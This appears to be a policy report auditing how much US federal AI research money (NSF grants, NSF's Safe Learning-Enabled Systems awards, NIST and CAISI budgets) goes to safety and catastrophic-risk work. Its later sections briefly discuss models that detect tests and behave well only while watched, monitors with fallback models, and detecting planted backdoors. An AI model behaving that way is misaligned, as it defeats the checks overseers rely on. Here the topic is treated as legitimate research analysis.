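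The Commission also gave similar projects different coefficients. It counted railways at 100 per cent under the EU's main infrastructure fund but at 40 per cent under its regional funds. It applied the infrastructure fund's coefficients retroactively, which raised that fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion without any change to the projects. Without the extra €10 billion, the reported share would have been about 19.2 per cent, just short of the target.

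The Commission has defended the method as easy to apply and cheap to administer. In an earlier audit, the European Court of Auditors asked it to correct overestimates in rural development spending. The Commission agreed only in part, replying that the method had to stay stable until the budget period ended. It also refused to collect separate data on cutting emissions and on adapting to climate change, citing the administrative burden. These concerns are reasonable, since trends cannot be measured with a method that changes every year. But the Commission had been willing to revise the infrastructure figures within the same budget period.

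### What carries over to AI

GAO distinguished research on a technology's risks from use of the technology for safety, and AI budgets need the same distinction. Testing whether a language model can help someone make a pathogen is research on a risk from AI. Using AI to spot disease outbreaks in hospital records protects people from a hazard that would exist without AI. A ministry could label both "AI safety", but only the testing belongs in the strict share.

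The coder should classify a project by the source of the hazard, whatever tool the researchers use. GAO accepted projects on detecting nanomaterials in workplaces as safety research but rejected nanotechnology-based sensors for toxic gases, although both detect workplace hazards. By the same reasoning, building an AI system to catch another AI system deceiving its operators counts as research on AI risk, even though it also uses AI.

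Applications need their own category, because officials will otherwise put them under the nearest heading. None of the seven categories set out earlier clearly fits an AI flood-warning system, for example, so a coder might put it under general reliability. It would be better to list such projects separately and leave them out of both the strict and the broad share. An auditor should also check whether an agency has counted all its AI work as safety because safety is its mission, as NIOSH did with nanotechnology.

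How agencies classify research matters more when they have a fixed spending target. In 2008 a draft House bill would have reserved at least 10 per cent of federal nanotechnology research money for work on risks, or roughly $150 million a year. That was about four times the official figure for 2006 and more than seven times the total for highly relevant research in Maynard's full inventory. Agencies could have closed much of the gap by classifying more of their research as work on risks. A government that reserved a share of its AI budget for safety would give agencies the same incentive unless it also set fixed rules for what counts as safety research.

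GAO's 18 per cent figure cannot be used to correct AI budgets. It measures errors against a definition that covered every health and environmental risk of nanotechnology, including minor ones, while a strict share for AI covers only very large harms. A fairness programme labelled "safe AI" could have an accurate description of every project and still have a strict share of zero.

AI projects are also harder to separate by purpose. Studying whether carbon nanotubes damage lungs is clearly different from designing a nanotube battery, but interpretability research may help developers both control a language model and improve it. Maynard's grades suit such cases better than a yes-or-no test, and his top two grades correspond fairly closely to the strict and broad shares. Coefficients are less suitable, because a 40 per cent "safety" weight on a large computing budget could add more to the safety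 total than all the projects that study catastrophic risk.

Climate auditors can compare spending with emissions, and the European auditors pointed out that emissions from EU farms had not fallen since 2010. AI auditors have no comparable measure to check stated purposes against. The climate audit shows why stated purposes alone are not enough. The auditors accepted €28 billion of "greening" payments to farmers as consistent with the Commission's method because the law mentioned climate objectives, although an evaluation published by the Commission had found that the payments probably had little effect on emissions.

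GAO could also ask agencies for every project they had counted and question the officials who had classified them, but outside researchers can usually do neither. A public list of projects with their costs would let them repeat most of what GAO did. Maynard told Congress that any assessment of research spending without public data on individual projects was "worthless", which is too harsh because even a rough total can show growth.

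## NSF grants for trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2022

NSF is easier to audit than most agencies because it funds outside research. In GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, NSF division director Michael Littman said that the agency has no in-house researchers building AI systems and supports the field through grants. Outsiders can therefore see most of what it funds by reading its award abstracts.

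*Trust Issues*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, classified NSF grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. That period ended on September 30, 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and both AI safety research and NSF have changed a good deal since. The study remains useful because newer classifications of AI research cover papers, not NSF grants.

### How the Federation sorted the grants

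The Federation looked only at NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. It searched the award database for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "NLP". None of the terms concerned safety, so the search did not favour safety projects. It returned about 1,000 awards a year. Many had little to do with AI, because the Federation preferred to discard irrelevant awards later than to miss relevant ones. The Federation thought it had found nearly all the directorate's AI grants, but it may have missed some because its terms did not include "deep learning", "neural network" or "robotics".

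For each year, the Federation drew a random sample of 100 awards and sorted them by hand from their titles and abstracts. It had four categories for trustworthy AI research (interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy), one for advancing what AI systems can do, and one for applying existing methods in other fields. It counted shared computing clusters as advancing what AI systems can do. It put awards that were not about AI under "other" and excluded them from the calculation.

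The Federation assigned every AI grant a main purpose, and gave some a second or third. For example, a new method that beat existing models and was easier to interpret would count mainly as capabilities research, with interpretability second. Many abstracts described efforts to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups, but the Federation did not count these efforts as fairness research because its fairness category covered only the behaviour of models. Counting them could have made the fairness category look much larger.

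### What it found

| Kind of research | Share of the directorate's AI grant money | Trend the Federation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | None |
| Interpretability | About 2% | None |
| Fairness | About 2% | None |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 | Sharp rise |
| All four, as the main purpose | 10 to 15% in most years | None |
| All four, including partial focus | About 18% over the five years | Not given |

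Toney and Probasco (2023) note in *Who Cares About Trust?*, a study of research clusters, that most papers address trustworthy AI only in part or in one application. The 18 per cent figure includes such projects at full cost, which explains the gap between the last two rows.

These percentages describe only the computing directorate, so they cannot be applied to the nearly $800 million a year that NSF as a whole spent on AI. NSF planned to spend about $342 million on AI in the directorate in fiscal 2024. At the same rates, $34 million to $51 million of that would have gone to trustworthy AI, compared with around $20 million a year for the agency's named programmes. This estimate is rough because it applies old percentages to a later budget.

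### Whether the sample could show a trend

Each yearly estimate is based on fewer than 100 grants because the Federation discarded the awards that were not about AI. It did not report how many remained, but NSF's figures give a rough idea. According to GovCIO Media, the whole agency funded about 500 new AI projects in fiscal 2023, while the Federation's search found about twice that many awards each year in a single directorate. If earlier years were similar, at most about 50 of each year's 100 awards were AI grants. The number could be higher, since several universities can hold separate awards for one joint project and the Federation may have defined AI more broadly than NSF did.

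If the sample contained 50 AI grants of equal size a year and the true share of trustworthy AI was 12 per cent, the standard error would be about 4.6 percentage points. A single year's estimate could then plausibly fall between 3 and 21 per cent. Even with 80 grants a year, the range would be about 5 to 19 per cent.

Comparing two years is harder still, because both estimates have errors. With 50 grants in each year, the difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the true share had doubled from 12 to 24 per cent between 2018 and 2022, the samples would probably not have shown it clearly. The Federation said only that it saw no dramatic shift, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the share was stable. Five yearly samples of 50 from an unchanging portfolio would typically differ by about 11 points between the highest and lowest years. The published figures mostly differ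 by less than that, so their similarity does not show that the portfolio stayed the same.

The Federation defended the sample size by saying it did not expect the proportions to change much if it read 20 or 30 per cent of the awards instead of 10. But precision depends mainly on the number of grants in the sample, not on the fraction of the list sampled. Reading 300 awards a year, with about 150 AI grants among them, would have reduced the standard error to about 2.7 points.

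Combining the five years gives a much better estimate. With 250 AI grants and a share of 12 per cent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points and the plausible range is 8 to 16 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because the Federation measured shares of money, and grants differ in size. Still, "roughly a tenth of the money, perhaps somewhat more" is a reasonable summary of the period.

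The rise in privacy research is the only trend the Federation reported among the four, and its summary and the body of its study give different figures for it. The summary gives an increase from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, while the body gives under 1 per cent in 2018 and over 6 per cent in 2022. The starting figures are compatible, but the final ones are not if both refer to 2022. Any multiple quoted for the growth would be unreliable, because the summary implies a fiftyfold increase and the body may imply only a sixfold or sevenfold one. In a sample of 50, one average grant is 2 per cent of the money, so the 0.1 per cent was probably a single, very small privacy grant in the 2018 sample.

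By the same arithmetic, 6 per cent is about three average grants. If three privacy grants had been equally likely to turn up in either year's sample, all three would have fallen in 2022 about one time in eight, which would be weak evidence of a rise. But the Federation says the increase began around 2020. If the share stayed near 5 per cent from then on, the last three samples held seven or eight privacy grants and the first two held one or none, which is harder to explain by chance. Privacy funding probably grew, but the sample cannot show by how much. Interpretability and fairness had only about one grant each a year, so the sample could hardly have shown a trend in either.

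### How much could have been catastrophic-risk work

The Federation's "robustness/safety" category includes robustness research and work on identifying risks and ways a system might fail. Most of its projects would count here as general reliability, and some as security of AI systems, not as catastrophic-risk work.

Catastrophic-risk grants would most naturally have fallen under robustness or interpretability, which together received about 8 per cent of the money. That figure is a rough ceiling for the strict share, and allowing for sampling error raises it to about 11 per cent. The share could be as low as zero, because the Federation did not record whether any project was aimed at catastrophe. It could also exceed the ceiling, since a grant for teaching AI systems to follow human preferences might have fallen under capabilities even if its stated purpose was to prevent loss of control.

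Anyone could narrow this range fairly easily, because the Federation published its sample with the category it gave each grant. If 250 of the 500 awards were about AI, about 45 had at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI. Two people could reread the abstracts of those grants in a day or two and count how many have catastrophic risk as their stated main purpose. They would also need to check the rest of the sample for miscategorized projects, which would take longer.

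Rereading the abstracts would still show only the intentions stated in them, and the Federation acknowledges that it may have missed aims that appear only in the full applications. It also recommended that NSF ask every AI applicant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and tell reviewers to favour work with such benefits. This might have improved the research, but it would have made later audits harder, because applicants would have had a strong reason to mention trustworthiness in every abstract, whatever they planned to do.

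### Newer classifications

Since the Federation's study, language models have made it practical to classify a whole body of research instead of a sample. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, used one to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It counted 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with most of the growth after 2022.

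Other counts define safety differently, and some compare it with a different body of research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a project that tracks research worldwide, trained a model to find articles that fit what it calls a "very broad" definition of safety.

| Classification | What it measures | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | AI grant money at NSF's computing directorate, 2018–2022 | Interpretability, robustness, fairness, privacy | 10–15% in most years |
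| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers from selected institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Eight kinds of "safety and reliability" research | 14% academic, 20% corporate |
| ETO | AI articles worldwide, 2018–2023 | Safety, security and related concerns | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2022 | Misalignment and risks from frontier systems | 0.7% |
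| Silva and Oduro | Papers at ten conferences, 2020 and 2025 | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control, catastrophic risk | 0.5%, then 6.4% |

Definitions explain only part of the variation. ETO defines safety broadly but reports a low share, probably because it compares safety articles with all AI research, including the many articles that apply AI in medicine, engineering and other fields. The growth in Silva and Oduro's figures shows that the year matters too.

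The 0.7 per cent is the most useful comparison for the Federation's period because it excludes fairness and most work on everyday reliability. Grants come before the papers they pay for, so the 1.5 per cent for 2023 may be a better guide to the last grants in the sample. Both figures are probably too high for a strict share, since they include interpretability and adversarial robustness research that isn't aimed at catastrophic risks. If NSF's grants resembled conference papers, the strict share was probably around 1 per cent or less, far below the 8 per cent ceiling. NSF may have differed from the conferences, and the only way to find out is to read the grants.

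The 2026 analysis also matched each safety paper's opening page and acknowledgements against a list of safety organisations and funders, then used a language model to check the matches. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to an organisation on the list. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 acknowledgements, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Public grants may have paid for many of the other 1,700 or so papers, but the search was built around specialist safety funders, so it can't show how many.

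Researchers can link papers to public funders, but many papers name no funder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) connected AI conference papers from 2018 to 2022 with industry, public and non-profit funders, and a researcher could add a safety classification to data of that kind. ETO's *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* found funding data for only about a third of the papers it examined.

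*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, whose timeline runs to June 2026, lists about $764 million in individual AI safety grants and programmes since 2005 and attributes $20 million of it to NSF. The Federation's percentages suggest that NSF's computing directorate alone could spend more than $20 million on trustworthy AI in a single year. The *Genealogy* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this depends on which programmes it includes and how much of each it counts as safety work. Its largest category, "field-building", includes a large British government research programme alongside funds and fellowships.

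Official classifications are less helpful. The first priority in the National Science and Technology Council's table of federal work is "fundamental and responsible AI research", and the examples include finding new housing in satellite images for the census and developing algorithms for air combat. Even if the table gave dollar figures, readers could not tell how much went to responsible AI.

Repeating the Federation's study for later years would now be fairly easy. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) analysed every public NSF and NIH award abstract from the period it covers, though to study researchers' use of language models, not safety. Classifying all of the roughly 1,000 awards a year would remove the sampling error but not errors of judgement. But the abstracts have changed, because applicants can now have a language model write parts of a proposal, which NSF encourages them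 to disclose. The stated purpose may therefore be a weaker guide to what an award funds than it was in the Federation's sample.

### NSF since 2022

NSF's language has moved away from the emphasis the Federation described, though its grants may not have changed as much. Its 2024 budget proposal made "the frontiers of trustworthy AI" a central aim. In a later letter to computing researchers, NSF said its work supported the White House AI Action Plan, which aims for faster innovation, new infrastructure and American leadership. The letter announced $100 million for AI institutes and their coordination hub, and gave materials discovery, human–AI collaboration and education as examples of the institutes' work.

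The older label is still used in places. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) received $20 million from NSF and NIST in 2023 and was still awarding seed grants in August 2026, according to *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition for Trustworthy AI Research* (Ventsias, 2026). The institute describes its purpose as increasing trust in AI through participatory research, with a focus on human rights (TRAILS, 2025). That work belongs mainly under fairness, privacy and transparency. NSF's 2027 budget request also lists Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace among its agency-wide investments, so a search for "trustworthy" would also return cybersecurity grants.

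The agency is also making fewer grants. AIMBE (2026), a society of medical and biological engineers, counts 8,377 new awards in fiscal 2025, down 21 per cent. Congress rejected the deep cuts the administration sought for 2026, George Mason University reports, and NSF received $8.75 billion. The administration has asked for roughly $4 billion for 2027, according to *Trump's FY2027 Budget Would Slash NSF Funding by 55 Percent* (Cummings, 2026).

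The 2026 request proposed cutting NSF's overall budget but gave priority to AI, quantum science and the agency's technology directorate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. It would still have cut AI spending in the computing directorate from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million, while raising it in biology from $20 million to $50 million. Congress did not accept the overall cuts, so the final division may differ. If AI money does shift from computing to biology, an audit of the computing directorate alone will cover less of NSF's AI research than it did in 2022.

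## The NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is small enough to count award by award, whereas the Federation had to estimate from samples. None of the programme's first 11 awards clearly has catastrophic risk as its main stated purpose, although the word "safe" in its name and partial funding from a philanthropy concerned with catastrophic risk suggested that its strict share would be high.

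*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF's February call for proposals, offered $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the total, under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, also put its name to the call. Both philanthropies could observe the review process and read anonymous reviews, but NSF chose which proposals to fund.

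### What NSF asked for

A learning-enabled system is one that contains machine learning, such as a drone that steers by a neural network. NSF offered small grants of up to $800,000 over three years and large ones of up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants had to define "end-to-end" safety for their system, which usually means the safety of the whole system, not just one component. They also had to list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and to test their methods rigorously. NSF returned large-grant proposals without review if they did not include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

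NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy, which was a sensible protection against relabelling.

It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which probably lowered the strict share. When a model helps with weapons or a large-scale cyberattack, a person is usually misusing it, and much of the defence consists of stopping that person from getting round its safeguards. Research on loss of control was still eligible. NSF's list of behaviours to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to how researchers describe a misaligned system. The call also mentioned methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models.

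### The first 11 awards

NSF announced the first round on October 31, 2023, in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. The table is based on the project summaries NSF published with the announcement, and on universities' own accounts where these add detail. "Reliability" is short for general reliability and robustness.

| Project | Universities | System studied | Category |
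|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware learning "in the wild" | Wisconsin–Madison | Machine learning models in general | Reliability, broad share |
| Vision-based safety supervisor | Princeton | Self-driving cars, home robots | Reliability |
| Learning-enabled power systems | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power systems | Reliability |
| Safe distributional reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning in general | Reliability, broad share |
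| Specification-guided reinforcement learning | Pennsylvania | Kitchen robot | Reliability, broad share doubtful |
| Generative AI safety, near and long term | Harvard | Systems like ChatGPT | Reliability, broad share, possibly strict |
| Guaranteed tubes for safe learning | Illinois, South Carolina | Cars and quadrotor drones | Reliability |
| Offline design and online adaptation | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Four-legged robot | Reliability, broad share doubtful |
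| CRASH | Virginia | Self-driving car software | Reliability |
| Qualitative and quantitative safety assessment | Nebraska, Augusta | Small autonomous cars | Reliability |
| Safety constraints in sequential generation | UCLA, Illinois | Generative AI | Reliability, broad share |

Only the Harvard project could plausibly count toward the strict share. Its researchers want mathematical assurances that generative AI systems will not stray from their intended behaviour, along with checks and fail-safes. A very capable system that strayed could be out of control, and "long term" in the title suggests the researchers have future systems in mind. But a chatbot that gives bad medical advice has also strayed, and the summary does not mention very large harms. The project therefore counts toward the broad share unless the full abstract shows that it aims to prevent a catastrophe.

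Three other projects count toward the broad share because their methods are not tied to a particular machine. The UCLA and Illinois team lists several aims, including less bias and AI systems that follow human values. Wisconsin's method flags data unlike a model's usual inputs, and could in principle do the same for an advanced model. The Michigan project concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The "distributional" kind predicts the whole range of results an action might have, not only the average, so it can account for rare disasters.

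The two Pennsylvania projects are harder to classify. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reports that one team will test its methods on a walking robot in a search-and-rescue exercise but hopes they will work on many kinds of system. The other team is developing a general framework for reinforcement learning and will test it by having a robot cook pasta and set a table. Counting either project means assuming both that the method works outside robotics and that it works on a highly capable model. The broad share allows only one such assumption, so it excludes both projects, though a more generous coder might include them.

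The strict share excludes the power systems project because a learned controller that fails in a storm is not out of control in the sense used here, even if the failure causes a long regional blackout that kills many people.

### Shares of the money

NSF's announcement gives a total of $10.9 million but no amounts for individual awards. Under the limits in the call, eleven small grants could have come to at most $8.8 million. Eight small grants and three large ones, all at their limits, would come to exactly $10.9 million, so at least three of the awards must have been large, and NSF may well have divided the money that way.

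Two of the large grants are fairly easy to identify. Mallon classes the kitchen robot project as a large grant. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* is listed at $750,000 over four years, and only large grants could run that long, so the sum is probably one university's share of a bigger award. The estimates below assume the eight-and-three split and treat every other project that could have received a large grant as a candidate for the third.

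| Share | By number of awards | By money (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0% | 0% |
| Strict, if the Harvard project qualifies | 9% | 7% or 14% |
| Broad | 36% | 36% or 42% |
| Broad, with both Pennsylvania projects | 55% | 57% or 63% |

The award records would give exact figures for the last column, but these are unlikely to change the results much. No grant could exceed $1.5 million, so even a mistake about the Harvard project would change the strict share by at most 14 percentage points.

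Classifying the money by donor would give a different answer. Open Philanthropy recorded its $5 million under risks from advanced AI, so a quarter of the programme would count as catastrophic-risk work regardless of what the project abstracts describe. The acknowledgements could also mislead. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy, but the project aims to prevent accidents such as collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians.

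### The second round

At least four more awards date from 2024. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to the University of Illinois for detecting and reducing false, inconsistent or harmful answers from language models. One of the project's three aims is called "alignment safety", which mainly means avoiding false or misleading answers to users. The project is reliability work, and it can count toward the broad share because its automatic measures of unsafe behaviour are meant for language models in general.

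The other three concern physical machines or the control methods behind them:

- The University of New Hampshire received about $1.5 million for robots that help older people stay in their homes, according to University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*.
- Purdue University is testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions, as listed by CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled machines.
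- Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports $400,000 for work on control theory and reinforcement learning, with drones as the example. The grant is part of a collaborative award, so the full sum may be larger.

The abstract of CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* opens by repeating much of NSF's own description of the programme, including the need to withstand extreme events and monitor for unsafe behaviour. Its more specific part is about control theory and autonomous systems, so the project counts as reliability work.

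With these four awards added to the first 11, the broad share is 5 out of 15, or a third, and the strict share is still zero or one award. But the four are not a random sample, because they come from university news pages and a site for specialists in physical systems, where a theoretical project on language models would be less likely to appear. The three known amounts total about $2.7 million, while roughly $9 million of the planned $20 million remained after the first round, so the rest of the round could change the totals considerably.

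The programme seems to have made no new calls since its original one, which covered only 2023 and 2024. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now marked "archived" and lists no later deadline, though several of the grants run until 2027. NSF has also funded related work outside the programme. For example, it granted Northeastern University $9 million for a platform on which researchers can study the internal computations of large language models.

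### Why so much of it was control engineering

In February 2025 the grant holders met other AI researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the grant holders came from control theory (the mathematics of keeping a machine within set limits), cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) or formal methods (proofs that software meets a specification). The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to broaden the discussion.

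The demand for end-to-end guarantees probably favoured these fields, although neither NSF nor the workshop report says so. A control engineer can define safety for a drone as a set of permitted positions and speeds, then try to prove the drone never leaves it. Nobody has an equally precise definition of "does not deceive its user". The workshop participants noted that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. A robotics laboratory also had a machine ready for the experiment NSF required for large grants.

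The call did allow other approaches. NSF accepted safety claims based on experiments as well as proofs, conceded that proving a system safe for every input might be impossible, and welcomed work on general-purpose models. The Harvard team and both groups working on language models found ways to meet the call's terms.

Another possible explanation is that NSF wanted research on robots. The workshop report describes the need for safe operation in control and robotics as the catalyst for the programme. The timing may also have mattered, since the first deadline came only six months after the release of ChatGPT, when fewer academics worked on the safety of language models. A list of rejected proposals would help distinguish between these explanations, but NSF keeps reviews confidential and normally names only the funded projects.

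Other safety funders supported a different mix of projects. In January 2024, the month of NSF's second deadline, Open Philanthropy recommended a direct $1 million grant to study whether language models form internal models of their users and of themselves, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. Most of the projects featured in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a research programme of the foundation Schmidt Sciences, concern language models or AI agents, including one on deception and another on agents' long-term behaviour. The contrast suggests that the form of NSF's call, or the researchers it reached, affected NSF's mix of projects more than the donor's interests did.

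### Whether the work helps with advanced AI

People who expect safety engineering to transfer can cite methods that do not depend on a particular machine. Taylor Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, reports that the Illinois and South Carolina team plans to pass control between a high-performance learned component and a more dependable conventional one. An AI developer could similarly let a capable model do a task and switch to a weaker, more trusted model whenever a monitor raises an alarm.

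AI agents strengthen this argument because they act as well as produce text. A rule such as "Never delete a file outside this folder" is as precise as a speed limit, and ordinary software can check each action against it. Workshop participants proposed building formal verification into how agents work, but they also asked whether anyone could ever guarantee that an agent's use of other software was safe.

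USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026) describes a plan by Tu, an engineer with a background in robot safety, to study AI models using ideas from systems that keep machines stable in unpredictable surroundings. The plan shows that specialists think these methods are worth trying on AI models, but it is not yet evidence that they work.

The first objections to transfer concern scale and specification. A standard test for verification tools uses collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with only a few hundred artificial neurons. According to the workshop report, strong formal bounds on the behaviour of large language models are difficult to achieve in practice. Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain, but they depend on assumptions about the inputs a system will meet. They can also miss rare events, which is a serious weakness when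 those events are catastrophic.

A drone does not try to fool its monitor, so engineers can test it in wind and rain and reasonably expect it to behave in much the same way outside the laboratory. Some of the worst scenarios for advanced AI involve a model that recognises a test and behaves well until the test is over. Passing any number of tests would then be little evidence of how it behaves afterwards. NSF's call excludes adversaries, which makes this problem worse because security researchers are the people most used to opponents that adapt.

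Robotics researchers can also learn from failures, which may not be possible with catastrophic risks. One of the Pennsylvania teams wants its robots to record unexpected situations in the field so that it can use the data to improve the next design. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," the project's leader, Nikolai Matni, told Mallon. This method works well when a failure destroys only one machine. It could still help with an advanced model's small failures, if they resemble the large ones closely enough to give warning.

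Monitors, fallback systems and limits on an agent's actions therefore seem more likely to transfer than proofs about a whole system. Even these would need testing against a model that tries to get round them. To see how much has transferred so far, an auditor could count the programme's publications that report experiments on language models or agents, and check how often researchers who work on those systems use the methods.

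## The NIST AI budget and CAISI

Unlike NSF, NIST does much of its AI work in-house, so few award abstracts show what its budget pays for. NIST had $56 million for AI in fiscal 2026, including about $11 million for CAISI, the unit that tests advanced models. CAISI probably does most of NIST's catastrophic-risk work, so the strict share of the AI budget is unlikely to be much above a fifth and may be well below that.

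### A floor for AI and a ceiling for CAISI

For 2026, the appropriations committees set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and a maximum of $10 million for efforts to "expand on" this work through CAISI. NIST could have met both conditions without giving CAISI any money. It could also have spent more than the minimum on AI by finding money elsewhere in its research account, but CAISI's maximum would still have been $10 million.

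Later figures suggest that the $10 million was roughly CAISI's whole budget, although the word "expand" in the passage that Federal Budget IQ quotes could mean that it was an addition. NIST's 2027 budget submission gives CAISI an "existing base" of $11 million. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) puts the allocation at $10 million a year. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which may include money from other sources.

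NIST's $11 million is 19 per cent of the $56.9 million base for AI, which is the 2026 appropriation plus an allowance for inflation. The share is 18 per cent using the committees' two figures, and would be 26 per cent using IFP's figure.

NIST's AI funding grew in 2026 while funding for the rest of its research shrank. *NIST Budget Update*, a March slide deck by Gates and Szakal (2026), reports that NIST's total budget rose by $690 million but its research programme lost $13.25 million. Projects requested by members of Congress and building work accounted for the whole increase. The "major increase" for NIST that MacKenzie welcomed in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* therefore did not go to research in general. The AI budget line still rose from $51 million to $56 million.

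### The other $45 million

NIST does not publish what the AI line buys outside CAISI, but its staff numbers allow a rough estimate of how much goes on people. The line was to pay for the equivalent of 82 full-time staff in 2026, including those at CAISI. Pay and benefits come to about $238,000 per full-time post across the wider programme, which also covers quantum science and biotechnology. If AI staff cost about the same, they would account for $19.5 million, or 35 per cent of the appropriation. The other $36 million or so would go on contracts, equipment, computing, grants and other costs.

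NIST's table of costs by type does not help much with those other costs because it combines all three fields. NIST expected the programme's obligations to rise by $84.7 million in 2026, including a rise of $54.1 million in "other services from non-Federal sources", which could cover almost anything NIST buys from an outside supplier. The table does not show how much of that $54.1 million is for AI.

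Descriptions of individual projects are more useful. NIST (2026) listed its security-related AI work in workshop slides from January, and it also keeps a running list of its AI news. The table below codes some of the work outside CAISI that these sources describe.

| Work | What it does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Guides organisations in managing many kinds of AI risk | Standards and measurement |
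| Dioptra | Provides software for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy | Standards and measurement |
| Testbed with sequestered data | Tests models on data kept apart for the purpose | Standards and measurement |
| TrojAI challenge | Tests tools that look for hidden behaviour planted through poisoned training data | Security of AI systems, broad share |
| Taxonomy of adversarial machine learning | Gives engineers common terms for attacks and defences | Security of AI systems |
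| Control overlays | Adapt security controls to AI systems | Security of AI systems |
| Tests of differential privacy | Check mathematical guarantees that personal data stay private | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
| Centres run with MITRE | Promote the development and use of AI | Adoption support |
| Fire evacuation model | Uses AI to find safe routes out of a building | Application, outside both shares |

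None of these projects has catastrophic risk as its main stated purpose. TrojAI can count toward the broad share because a model with a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears resembles a model that hides its own aims, so a tool that detects the first might help detect the second. The fire model uses AI to protect people from a hazard unrelated to AI, which raises the same problem GAO found in nanotechnology budgets.

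The project run with MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the government, is the clearest case of adoption support. The work may well include security research, but MITRE announced it as a way to speed up American "development and adoption" of reliable, secure and trustworthy AI.

The table cannot be used to calculate shares of the $45 million, because the AI line may not fund every project listed. NIST has a separate $88 million line for cybersecurity and privacy, which may fund several of the security projects, and a $51 million line for resilience and fire research, which probably funded the evacuation model. To calculate exact shares, an auditor would have to ask NIST what each project cost and which account funded it.

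### The request for $16 million more

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $73 million for AI, $16.1 million more than the base. All of the increase was for CAISI. It was the only programme increase in NIST's request, which proposed cutting quantum science by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million.

NIST describes the purpose of the increase as faster AI innovation, "global adoption of American AI" and American dominance in technology and markets. It then lists more specific work: testing commercial systems, including for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese models, and following the progress of AI in the United States and abroad. The money falls into two parts:

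- $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and what threats they pose to national security.
- $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones), "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

Only some of the $11 million could belong in the strict share. Testing whether a model helps with weapons would count, but testing how well a Chinese model writes software would not, and NIST does not divide the money between the two. The $5 million is harder to classify. Measuring whether a model suppresses lawful opinions would fit best under fairness, privacy and transparency. If the aim is to persuade other countries to buy American models, the work is adoption support. Published evaluations could also cover weapons, but the stated purpose does not mention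 weapons.

If CAISI spent both its $11 million base and the $11 million for rapid testing entirely on catastrophic risk, the strict share of the requested AI line would be 30 per cent. The real share would be lower because CAISI also works on standards, foreign competition and ordinary security flaws.

The increase would pay for 34 new posts:

| Type of post | Titles and numbers |
|---|---|
| Research | 5 AI research scientists, 4 research engineers or scientists |
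| Testing | 5 AI evaluations scientists, 2 senior cyber offence specialists |
| Other technical work | 3 computer scientists, 3 IT specialists, 2 data scientists, 2 physical scientists, 2 members of technical staff |
| Standards | 1 AI standards architect |
| Management and support | 3 administrative or technical support staff, 1 programme manager, 1 management and programme analyst |

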